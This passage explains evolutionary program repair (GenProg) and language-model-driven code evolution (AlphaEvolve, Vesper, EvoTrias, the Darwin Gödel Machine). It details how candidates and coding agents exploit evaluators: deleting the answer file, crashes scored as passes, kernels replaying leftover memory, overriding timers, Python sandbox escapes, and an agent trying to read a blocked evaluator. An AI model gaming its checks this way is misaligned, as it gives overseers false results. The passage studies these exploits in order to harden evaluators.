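      a = a - b;
    else
      b = b - a;
  printf("%d", a);
  exit(0);
}
```

Given the inputs 0 and 55, the function prints the right answer, 55, but then loops forever, subtracting 0 from 55. The negative test requires it to print 55 and stop. One positive test requires it to print 21 for the inputs 1071 and 1029.

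GenProg first records which statements each test executes. The negative test runs the `printf` inside the first `if`, but the positive test doesn't, so GenProg concentrates its changes there. A mutation can delete a statement, insert another one after it, or swap it with another. GenProg copies the statements it inserts from elsewhere in the same program and never writes new ones, on the assumption that a program that mishandles a case in one place often handles a similar case correctly in another.

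In this example, it can copy `exit(0)` from the end of the function. A successful candidate might begin like this:

```
if (a == 0) {
  printf("%d", b);
  exit(0);
  a = a - b;
}
```

The program now stops after printing 55. The extra subtraction is an intron because `exit(0)` ends the program before the subtraction can run. GenProg then minimises the repair by discarding changes until removing any single remaining change would make a test fail. The final patch adds only `exit(0);`.

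The fitness function gives 1 point for each positive test passed and 10 for each negative test. Weimer and colleagues used five positive tests and one negative test for this program:

| Program | Positive tests passed | Negative tests passed | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Prints `b` and stops | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Repaired | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The second row assumes that `b` is not the right answer to any of the positive tests. That program no longer does any of the calculation, yet it scores twice as much as the original. GenProg would not report it as a repair, because the search continues until a candidate passes every test, but selection would favour it as a parent. With no positive tests, it would count as a complete success.

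### Searching larger programs

Each statement has a weight that affects how often GenProg changes it. Statements that only the negative tests execute have a weight of 1, and those that both positive and negative tests execute usually have a weight of 0.01. GenProg does not change the rest. Without this weighting, every attempt to repair the small example failed.

Weimer and colleagues tested the method on ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines. Each search used a population of 40 and ran for at most ten generations. On average, 59% of the trials found a repair, and a successful trial evaluated about 37 candidates. A full PushGP run on the programming exercises evaluates up to 1.2 million programs. GenProg can succeed with far fewer because it starts from a nearly correct program and moves whole statements.

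Editing whole statements also keeps the syntax valid, but GenProg doesn't have closure. In the first experiments, 32% of the candidates didn't compile, often because an inserted statement used a variable that didn't exist at its new position. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reduced this to less than 10% by inserting only statements whose variables exist at the destination. They also replaced the swap with an operation that overwrites one statement with a copy of another.

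GenProg originally stored each candidate as a complete program tree. For at least 36 of the 105 bugs in a later study, a population of these trees didn't fit in the 1.7 gigabytes of memory available. The version used in that study stored each candidate as a list of edits to the original program, such as "replace statement 81 with statement 44". Crossover joined the edit lists of two parents and kept each edit with a probability of one half.

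### Ordinary programs on a real computer

Weimer and colleagues recognised in 2009 that a program that deletes one temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the computer. They recommended running the tests in a virtual machine or other sandbox, with a time limit. Copying only existing statements gives the same partial protection as FINCH's reuse of existing instructions, but a copied statement can act on a different file if its variables have different values at the new position.

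In the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) reported that some candidates killed the command shell that had started them. Others allocated memory in an endless loop until Linux began killing processes to free some, sometimes including GenProg itself. Candidates also e-mailed software developers so often that Amazon, whose computers ran the experiments, warned the researchers that they appeared to be sending spam.

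The e-mails were a failure of containment, since they reached people outside the experiment. Amazon's cloud service runs each customer's software in a virtual machine that imitates a complete PC. This separates customers from one another, but it doesn't stop a program from using a network connection the customer has left open. Tierra's programs had no instruction for sending e-mail, but GenProg's candidates could send it through ordinary system services, so a sandbox would have had to block the messages.

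### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Other surprises came from weak tests. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented this, because a sorting program has to be able to return a list.

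In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the expected output, stored in a text file. Weimer reports that GenProg, working on binary or assembly code, found a "repair" that deleted the file `trusted-output.txt` and printed nothing. Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, add that the deletion gave the rest of the population perfect scores. The researchers inspected the programs that suddenly had perfect scores and found that they were still broken.

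The evaluator let candidates delete the answer file and gave a perfect score when that file was missing. Either denying candidates write access to both the file and its directory or treating a missing file as a failure would have prevented these false scores. A safer design gives the candidate only the input, collects its output, and compares that output with the answers in a separate process.

The evaluator limited each candidate's processor time to catch infinite loops. The sleeping programs used almost no processor time while they waited, so they could wait forever without reaching the limit. An additional, generous limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

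Weimer also describes an error in the connection between GenProg and the tests for PHP, a web programming language. GenProg produced programs that always crashed, and the evaluator recorded the crashes as passes. The error came from inconsistent readings of the number that Unix returns when a program ends. One part of the number holds the exit code, which is 0 for success, and another holds the signal that killed the program, if any. After a memory fault on Linux, the signal is 11 but the exit code is 0, so software that reads only the exit code would treat the crash as a success.

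GenProg's developers expected infinite loops in the tests, but they also encountered them during compilation. Some language interpreters complete their build by running a freshly built version of themselves, so a faulty candidate can run before testing starts. The time limit and the sandbox therefore have to cover compilation too.

Some tests were faulty before GenProg used them. Weimer found tests that passed only before 31 December 2012, or only if files had particular modification times. He suggested asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. An empty program passes a test that checks only that the program finishes within ten seconds, or only that its output lacks a forbidden phrase. GenProg's developers also added a check, run before each search, that the original program compiled, passed all the positive tests and failed all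 the negative ones.

### The 55 reported repairs

The 2012 study was much larger than the first. Le Goues and colleagues collected 105 bugs from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The programs' developers had fixed all the bugs by hand. GenProg ran ten searches for each bug and reported repairs for 55. The computing cost $403 in total, or $7.32 per reported repair.

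When Le Goues and colleagues let all the searches continue after the first success, they obtained 318 different patches for the 55 bugs. They compared two repairs in detail with the human versions, but did not inspect all 318 and left a study of patch quality to future work. They wrote that developers would have to inspect and validate any patch before using it.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches from GenProg and from two related systems, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. They also built a fourth system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminates the bug, including on inputs outside the suite.

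| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, none of the patches produced the right outputs on the original tests. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program returned an exit code of 0, so a program could print the wrong output, or none, and still pass. This is a fault in the evaluator, like the one that counted crashes as successes, but here it affected a published result.

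Of the 110 plausible patches that GenProg had produced, 104 had the same effect as a single change that removes functionality, such as deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Some of the patches from the three systems introduced new security vulnerabilities. Kali did at least as well as the others by making only changes that remove functionality. It could delete a line or block, force an `if` to take one branch every time, or insert a `return`.

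If only two bugs have correct patches, the $403 comes to about $200 per correctly repaired bug, not counting the cost of having a person identify those two patches. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Qi and colleagues concluded from the development records that 36 of the 105 cases were deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs. GenProg rearranges existing code, so it is unlikely to produce a new feature needed to pass a test. Even excluding those 36 cases, though, it correctly repaired at most two of the remaining 69.

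Qi and colleagues gave the "most influential paper" talk at the ISSTA software-testing conference in June 2025, ten years after the conference published their finding.

### Better tests or a better search?

GenProg's developers had long acknowledged that a repair depends on its tests. In 2009 they showed that without a test for POST requests, which send data to a web server, GenProg fixed a security hole in one server by disabling those requests. With the test, it found a repair that kept them. In his 2013 talk, Weimer described a repair's quality as the minimum of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality.

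Qi and colleagues tested whether better tests would produce better patches, as that formula suggests. They corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran every GenProg search that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg then produced no patches. The stronger tests prevented the false repairs, but the technique itself still failed to repair these bugs.

One explanation is that GenProg could not build the necessary repair from statements already in the program. Another system, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs because it allowed a wider range of changes. GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

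The fitness function may also have been too coarse to guide evolution. Most of the bugs had only one negative test. Suppose a program has 100 positive tests and one negative test worth two points, as in the 2012 study. The faulty program scores 100 and a successful repair scores 102. A candidate with half of the necessary change usually still fails the negative test, so it scores no more than the original. Selection then doesn't favour it, and the search becomes little better than random. This may be why RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster and with fewer attempts than GenProg.

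This weakens the case for evolution here more than the case for automatic repair. Prophet, which learns the features of successful patches from human changes to open-source projects, produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. Those changes gave it information about what good repairs usually look like, which no test suite contains.

### Tests kept out of the search

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied the same problem with a different method. Claire Le Goues, a co-author, had also helped develop GenProg. As in the PushGP experiments, the team judged the results on a held-out set of tests. A patch overfits if it passes the tests used to find it but fails some of the held-out ones.

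Suppose a program should print the median of three numbers, and the repair tests use the inputs (1, 2, 3), (9, 5, 2) and (4, 4, 7). The right answers are 2, 5 and 4, so a program that always prints the second number passes. It fails on (5, 1, 3), where the median is 3.

Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' course in C. The teacher's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, which made thorough testing feasible. Each assignment had two independent sets of six to ten tests. The teacher wrote one set from the assignment's requirements. The researchers generated the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and finds inputs that exercise its different branches, and added tests by hand where KLEE fell short.

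Patches from GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) often broke behaviour that the repair tests did not cover. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the test suite exercised more of the code, and when the tests came from the teacher rather than being generated automatically.

Minimising a patch did not reduce overfitting, although simplifying evolved Push programs had helped them work on new inputs. A likely reason is that many bad patches are already as simple as possible. If a patch works by deleting a feature that no test covers, removing unnecessary edits will not restore the feature.

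The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs. They could see how many of the teacher's tests they passed but not the tests themselves, and the tools did no worse than the students. However, beginners are a low standard for software that people depend on, and the tiny programs may not represent large ones. Lo and Le Goues also found overfitting in repair tools that work out a patch by logical analysis of the program instead of evolutionary search. Overfitting can affect any method that accepts a patch because it passes a limited set of tests, whether the patch comes from evolution, a person or a language model.

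### Reading the patches

GenProg's final patches are among the easiest results of genetic programming to read because they are written in C and leave almost all of the original program unchanged. In the first experiments, the difference between the original and the repaired program averaged 54 lines before minimisation and four lines afterwards. Qi and colleagues could judge the patches because they could read them and compare them with the developers' own repairs.

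Even a short patch can have consequences that are hard to see. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg* (2012), describe a repair to PHP's text-replacement function, which contained an exploitable integer overflow. GenProg changed a few lines so that the function no longer replaced single characters and instead returned the text unchanged. This stopped the attack but also disabled all legitimate single-character replacements.

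To find out how much this mattered, they examined a room-booking system with 28 uses of the function. Eleven of these replaced longer strings and still worked, and many others ran only rarely. A few removed dangerous characters from text before it reached a database. The system stayed safe only because it had a second protection against such attacks. Without that, the patch would have opened a new security hole, and a reader could not have told from the patch which websites were at risk.

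Le Goues and colleagues also tested three repaired programs, including PHP, with 100,000 randomly generated web requests. None failed a request that it had handled before the repair. The researchers then tried ten variations of each original attack, and the repaired programs resisted them all. These results show that the patches worked against more than one particular form of each attack. They are weaker evidence that the patches preserved all other behaviour, because PHP passed the random-request test even though its patch disabled a feature.

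A patch can also be easy to maintain without being correct. An earlier study found that developers maintained code with GenProg patches as accurately as code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that most of those GenProg patches deleted functionality, which would make the code easier to maintain. Nothing in the earlier study indicates that any of the developers noticed the patches were wrong.

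GenProg's developers expected people to review its patches the way companies review fixes from strangers. The online backup company Tarsnap, for example, offered rewards for fixes and received about 200 over four months. It checked every one by hand and found that about 125 dealt only with spelling or style. It paid $1,265 in total and considered the money well spent. The University of Michigan's *Automated Program Repair*, a set of lecture slides, likewise argues that a company that trusts its own review process can accept a proposed patch from anyone.

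This works only if reviewing a patch takes less effort than writing one. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues cited earlier evidence that even incorrect automatic patches can help developers fix bugs faster. Qi and colleagues found that Kali's deletions often identified the exact lines that needed changing. A developer can use such a patch to help locate the fault, then write the repair by hand.

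## AlphaEvolve and related systems: source code rewritten by language models

GenProg can repair a program only with statements already in it, whereas a language model can write new ones. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to propose the mutations in evolutionary searches, while an automatic evaluator still scores the programs. Digital Red Queen evolved its Core War programs this way inside a simulator, but most such systems evolve ordinary source code, usually Python, and run it on a real computer.

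### A language model as the mutation operator

Random edits to source text usually break it. Changing one letter in `return x*x` might give `retuxn x*x`, which is a syntax error in Python. Suppose instead that a language model's prompt contains the original line, its outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 (0, 1 and 4), and the correct outputs (0, 2 and 6). Each output is too low by x, so a capable model will probably propose `return x*x + x`. Subtree crossover needed a lucky exchange between two parents to produce the same formula.

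These systems do without closure, since nothing guarantees that a proposed edit will run. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python functions to land a simulated spacecraft and gave the lowest score to any that raised an error. They also found that the contents of the prompt matter. With about 45 calls to GPT-4o, two methods that gave the model little feedback on why its programs failed produced programs that landed successfully in 22% and 16% of attempts. A method that described the earlier failures and added hints about the task reached 40%. Results varied widely between runs, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

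The approach goes back to *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to mutate Python programs that design simulated walking robots. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied it to open problems in mathematics. People wrote most of each program, and the language model rewrote one short function. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite whole files and change several parts of a program at once.

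Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve soon followed. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports that its open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. By 2026, some systems had replaced the single request to a language model with a coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and correct its own errors before submitting a program.

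### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

A person starts a run by supplying instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. One common test problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe a cycle that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share. On the circle problem, it works like this:

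1. The software picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, favouring those with high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's source code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the program. The prompt can include other successful programs as examples.
3. The language model replies with an edit, such as a new way of choosing the circles' starting positions.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, checks that the circles fit and adds up their radii.
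5. The software stores the program with its score, so that it can become a parent.

The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. To keep the search from settling on one design too early, AlphaEvolve divides its programs among several separate populations, called islands, that occasionally exchange their best members. It also uses MAP-Elites, the grid that Digital Red Queen uses to preserve unusual programs.

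*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve finds constructions but does not prove theorems. A valid packing shows that a given total radius is possible, but it takes a separate argument to show that no packing can exceed some limit. For 26 circles, a short argument gives a rough limit. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal. The total radius therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

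### What the searches found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line, even one that wraps around the edges. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

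Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on a wide range of mathematical problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that there were 67 problems and that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

On the circle problem, people had reached a total radius of 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358, an improvement of 0.07%. Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' agent-based system, reached 2.63599 with OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex, while OpenEvolve reached only 2.54142 with the same model and token budget. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model. That software seems to matter less with a stronger model, since OpenEvolve averaged 2.63598 with Claude Opus 5 in *Where Autonomy Belongs*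 (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

These searches test far fewer programs than PushGP does, but each program costs much more. In the setting most directly comparable to OpenEvolve, Vesper evaluated an average of 452 programs per run at $391 per run, or about 87 cents per program.

Coding agents can also work on software too large to fit in a prompt. Ai and colleagues used their system, EvoTrias, to improve part of OR-Tools, an optimisation library with about 680,000 lines of code. After 50 rounds, the modified solver scored 13.2% higher than the original on 300 test problems. The same coding agent gained only 4.6% when it spent 50 rounds refining its own patch without EvoTrias.

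### Where the evolved code runs

Like GenProg's candidates, evolved Python programs can use the host's files and network unless something outside them prevents it. Published systems differ in how much protection they provide. Ai and colleagues examined the code of OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve, EvoX and CORAL to see whether the language model could read the evaluator. In *AGENTGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) instead evolve the instructions and files that a coding agent starts with.

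| System | What surrounds the agent or its code | Access to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' landers | A sandbox that restricts Python's built-in functions | Not stated |
| OpenEvolve | A plain Python evaluator loads into the search software's own process | Nothing prevents reading it |
| AdaEvolve and EvoX | The same | The software puts its source code into some prompts |
| CORAL | By default, the agent can run any shell command | Instructions invite the agent to read the scoring code |
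| Vesper | Each agent has its own working folder and a one-hour time limit | Its code is in the repository that the agent edits |
| AGENTGA | An isolated workspace with a command shell and read-only data | A fixed program scores the results |
| EvoTrias | The agent can run only a few approved commands | Rules block the agent from reading it |

CORAL keeps its answer keys in a private folder. By default, however, the rule protecting this folder covers only one of the agent's tools, so the agent can still access the folder through the unrestricted shell.

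Guo and colleagues don't say which functions their sandbox removes, or whether it limits time, memory or network use. Removing built-in functions gives weak protection in Python, because a program can use one object's attributes to reach others. For example, `().__class__` gives the class of an empty tuple, and from there a program can reach the other classes in memory, some of which can open files or start programs. Selection would favor a lander program that did this only if it raised the program's score.

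Vesper gives each agent a Git worktree, a separate folder attached to a shared history of the code, so that agents running in parallel don't overwrite each other's files. A worktree is not a sandbox, because it doesn't change what the operating system allows a process to read, write or send. Ishibashi and colleagues mention no container, memory limit or block on network access.

If an evaluator runs inside the search software's process and imports an evolved program into it, all three share memory, which creates a risk similar to the one in Nordin's machine-code system. Python lets a program replace almost any function in that process. For example, the line `time.perf_counter = lambda: 0` makes a standard clock always return zero. An evaluator that measures speed with that clock would then record a running time of zero for every program.

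### Kernels that scored without computing

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor. The company later withdrew its claimed speed-ups because the system had exploited its evaluator.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) connects one of Sakana's kernels, meant to multiply triangular matrices, with a trick that reuses memory:

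1. The evaluator calculates the right answer with a trusted program and stores it in the graphics processor's memory.
2. It releases that memory, but the numbers remain there.
3. The kernel asks for an empty block of the same size, and the memory manager may hand back the block that held the answer.
4. The kernel returns the block without calculating anything, and the evaluator finds that the answer is correct.

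Such a kernel is very fast because it does no work. An evaluator could prevent this by overwriting the block before running the kernel.

A follow-up study demonstrated kernels that passed the checks in KernelBench, a set of test problems for this kind of code, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that some stored the outputs for particular inputs, while others relied on assumptions about their input values. It recommends testing kernels on input sizes not used in the search. This would expose stored answers, but a kernel could still pass by copying the evaluator's fresh answer from memory.

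Coding agents that write kernels use similar tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used automatic checks and a language model's review of the code to reject 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Rejected submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculate with less precise numbers, then convert the result | 259 |
| Replace the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Run the work where the timer doesn't record it | 100 |
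| Save correct outputs during the check and replay them during timing | 67 |

The true share of exploits could be higher, since the count includes only those that the checks caught.

### Loopholes in other evaluators

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to get harmful answers from a language model, in order to test their defences (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Some evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, so these prompts scored well. The team then changed the evaluator to count missing replies as failures. They liken the exploit to one in the mathematical study by Georgiev and colleagues, and report that surprises of this kind were common.

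The mistake resembles the one in the GenProg experiment where deleting the answer file earned a perfect score. It was also a containment problem, because the prompts disrupted servers that the evaluator had to use.

A checker that tests a mathematical condition only approximately can miss violations. For example, if a function must never fall below zero and the checker tests it at 1,000 points, a program could earn a higher score by adding narrow dips below zero between those points. Interval arithmetic, which Keijzer used to reject unsafe formulas, can check whole ranges.

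An evaluator can also compute part of the solution itself, leaving less for the program to report. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* describes a circle problem in which the evolved function returns only the centres and the evaluator computes the radius, so the program can't return a radius that doesn't fit.

Designing a good evaluator can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with short runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. If the score improves while the other measures don't, the evaluator is probably faulty.

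### How one false score spreads

Ishibashi and colleagues used OpenEvolve's settings for Vesper, with five islands of at most five programs each. The software picks a parent from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time and from the rest 30% of the time. When an island has five programs, the top fifth is a single program.

Suppose one program exploits a flaw in the evaluator to score 10 billion. On average, it becomes the parent of seven in ten new programs on its island. Many of its children inherit the exploit and displace legitimate programs with lower scores. No legitimate program can regain the top place, because a valid packing can't score above 2.88.

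After every 50 new programs, the software copies the best programs on each island to the neighbouring islands. The five islands form a ring, so if each exchange copies at least one program in both directions, a trick found on one island can reach all the others after two exchanges.

A trick can also spread through the prompts. Each OpenEvolve prompt contains the three highest-scoring programs as examples, so the language model can copy a trick from them even when the parent program it is editing doesn't use it. Crossover can spread a trick only by transferring the right piece of code intact, whereas a language model can write its own version after seeing one example.

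### A second agent that inspects the programs

After Vesper's evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that the agent flags as exploits can't become parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper twice in each of eight settings. They varied the inspection, the model that wrote the programs, and whether the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. The table gives the best valid total radius in each setting.

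| Model and database | Programs flagged | With inspection | Without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex, with database | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex, no database | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini, with database | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini, no database | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

These figures do not show that inspection improved the stronger model's results, as Ishibashi and colleagues write that it did, but they do show that it kept absurd scores out. Without inspection, the stronger model's highest recorded score was above 10 billion, and the researchers had to discard every score above 3 before they could report the best packing.

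That cutoff works because geometry limits the total radius to 2.88. A suitable cutoff would be much harder to find for the speed of a kernel or the accuracy of a predictor, where a false score may look plausible. Inspection may be more valuable on such problems, but this experiment didn't test it there.

Inspection also uses tokens that could be used to generate more programs. This may explain why the weaker model, which produced no flagged programs, scored lower, but two runs per setting are too few to be sure. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many legitimate programs the inspector flagged or how many exploits it missed. They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on one problem.

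### An evaluator that the agent cannot read

EvoTrias is meant to keep agents from overfitting to test cases they find in the evaluator. It gives the agent the goal and the rules, but the only feedback on the agent's program is a validity result, a score and some summary measurements.

Each agent's instructions forbid it to read the evaluator. This rule is enforced by a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can refuse the request. In one run on the circle problem, an agent tried to open `evaluator.py`, and the hook blocked the request and returned the reason.

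Ai and colleagues measured the effect on a task in which programs remove noise from signals. They ran each system three times with a readable evaluator and three times with a private one. Then they tested the finished programs on new kinds of signals and noise.

| System | Original signals, readable evaluator | Original signals, private evaluator | New kinds, readable evaluator | New kinds, private evaluator |
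|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.793 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.789 | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | 0.803 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.741 |

On average, being able to read the evaluator raised the score by 0.093 on the original signals but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signals. For CORAL with one agent, however, about half of the gain carried over to the new signals. Reading the evaluator can give an agent useful information about the task as well as the answers to particular tests. On the circle problem, which has only one fixed case, being able to read the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%.

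A private evaluator doesn't prevent exploits that a search finds by trial and error. GenProg's search produced candidates that passed faulty tests, even though it used no information about how those tests worked. The hook also checks only the agent's tool use. If the agent writes a program that opens the evaluator's file, the hook won't detect the attempt when the evaluator runs that program. Preventing this requires running the program in a sandbox.

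As a final test, Tan and colleagues submitted their chosen solutions to the data-science site Kaggle only after every search run had finished. This kept the search from adapting to Kaggle's scores, though it could still overfit the scores it used during the runs.

### How readable is the evolved code?

The FunSearch paper argues that a short program can be more useful than the object it builds. A list of 512 points in eight dimensions is hard to learn from, but a few lines of code that generate the points may reveal a pattern. This argument depends on the program staying short. FunSearch evolved functions of about 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines.

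Guo and colleagues' best lander program has 59 lines. They compare it with a neural network of about 10,000 parameters, trained by reinforcement learning. The evolved program landed successfully in 70% of attempts and the network in 60%, but the network had a higher average reward (214 compared with 144).

The published excerpt of the lander program is easy to follow. At high altitude, it first checks whether the craft is falling too fast. If so, it fires the main engine; if not, it checks whether the craft is tilted. A reader can see that a badly tilted craft in a fast fall would fire its main engine while still tilted. The full program has extra rules that may handle this case. An engineer could test the full program and reverse the order of the checks if necessary, but couldn't find or change such a rule by reading a neural network's parameters.

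Guo and colleagues also suggest that longer evolution makes programs simpler, because the code shrank from 80 lines to 59. But their table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs with the same method, so the evidence is weak.

Kramár and colleagues saw the code become more complicated. They used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A single run produced about 2,500 designs. They later tested two of them, one from early in the run and one from the end:

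| Probe | Weighted test error |
|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% |
| Early evolved design | 2.87% |
| Final evolved design | 2.53% |

The starting probe takes a weighted average over all the words in a request, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. The early evolved design instead takes the highest value that each of its detectors produces anywhere in the text, then combines those values. This simple change accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction in error. The final design adds complicated steps that control which signals pass through. It performed about as well as the best probe the researchers designed themselves, with no statistically significant difference.

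Late in the run, the best programs also contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", which Kramár and colleagues found hard to understand. They suspect the cause was one of their own prompts, which asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. As in Digital Red Queen, the comments may not match the code. Removing one component at a time and retraining the probe would show which parts reduce the error, much as Lenski and colleagues disabled individual instructions in Avida.

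## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that edit themselves

AlphaEvolve improves programs for a particular problem but doesn't change the software that asks the language model for edits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets evolution change part of that software too. It evolves a coding agent's own Python code, which contains the agent's tools, instructions and workflow. The language model that the agent calls stays fixed.

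The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help an agent that uses one language model and confuse an agent that uses another. Instead of requiring a proof, Zhang and colleagues give the changed agent programming tasks and count how many it solves.

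### One cycle of self-editing

The first agent has two tools. One runs commands in a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. The other views and creates files, and can change a file only by overwriting all of it. Starting from this agent, the software builds an archive by repeating five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
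3. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator gives the child ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. A child that passes gets up to 50 more, and the strongest candidates on one of the two benchmarks get another 140.
5. The software stores the child if its code runs and it can still edit files. Otherwise it discards the child.

As in autoconstructive evolution with Push, each parent builds its own child. But no agent can change the software that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this software fixed to save computation, and suggest that later work let agents edit it.

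Children often break. In the main run, only 51.3% of them could still edit code.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The software divides each weight by the total to get a probability. With only three agents in the archive, the probabilities might look like this:

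| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |

The best agent here is not the most likely to be chosen as a parent, because it already has nine children in the archive. Every agent that hasn't solved all its tasks still has some chance of being chosen, so the search can return to an old design that once looked unpromising.

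### Gains with and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests, much as GenProg accepted repairs that passed its tests. Polyglot contains exercises in several languages, including C++, Java and Rust, and most involve writing a single file. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, to edit themselves and to solve the SWE-bench tasks. They used OpenAI's o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks.

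Each version of the system produced its best agent from the same starting point:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, a bad edit stays in every later agent unless another edit repairs it. The full system keeps an archive, so it can return to an earlier agent and try a different edit. It can also build on agents that score lower than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent has two such ancestors, just as EQU in Avida depended on an earlier harmful mutation.

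Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that solve more programming tasks are also better at editing themselves. The third row gives the results of a test of this assumption, in which the starting agent made every edit. Progress slowed early, and only 32.5% of the children could still edit code, which supports the assumption.

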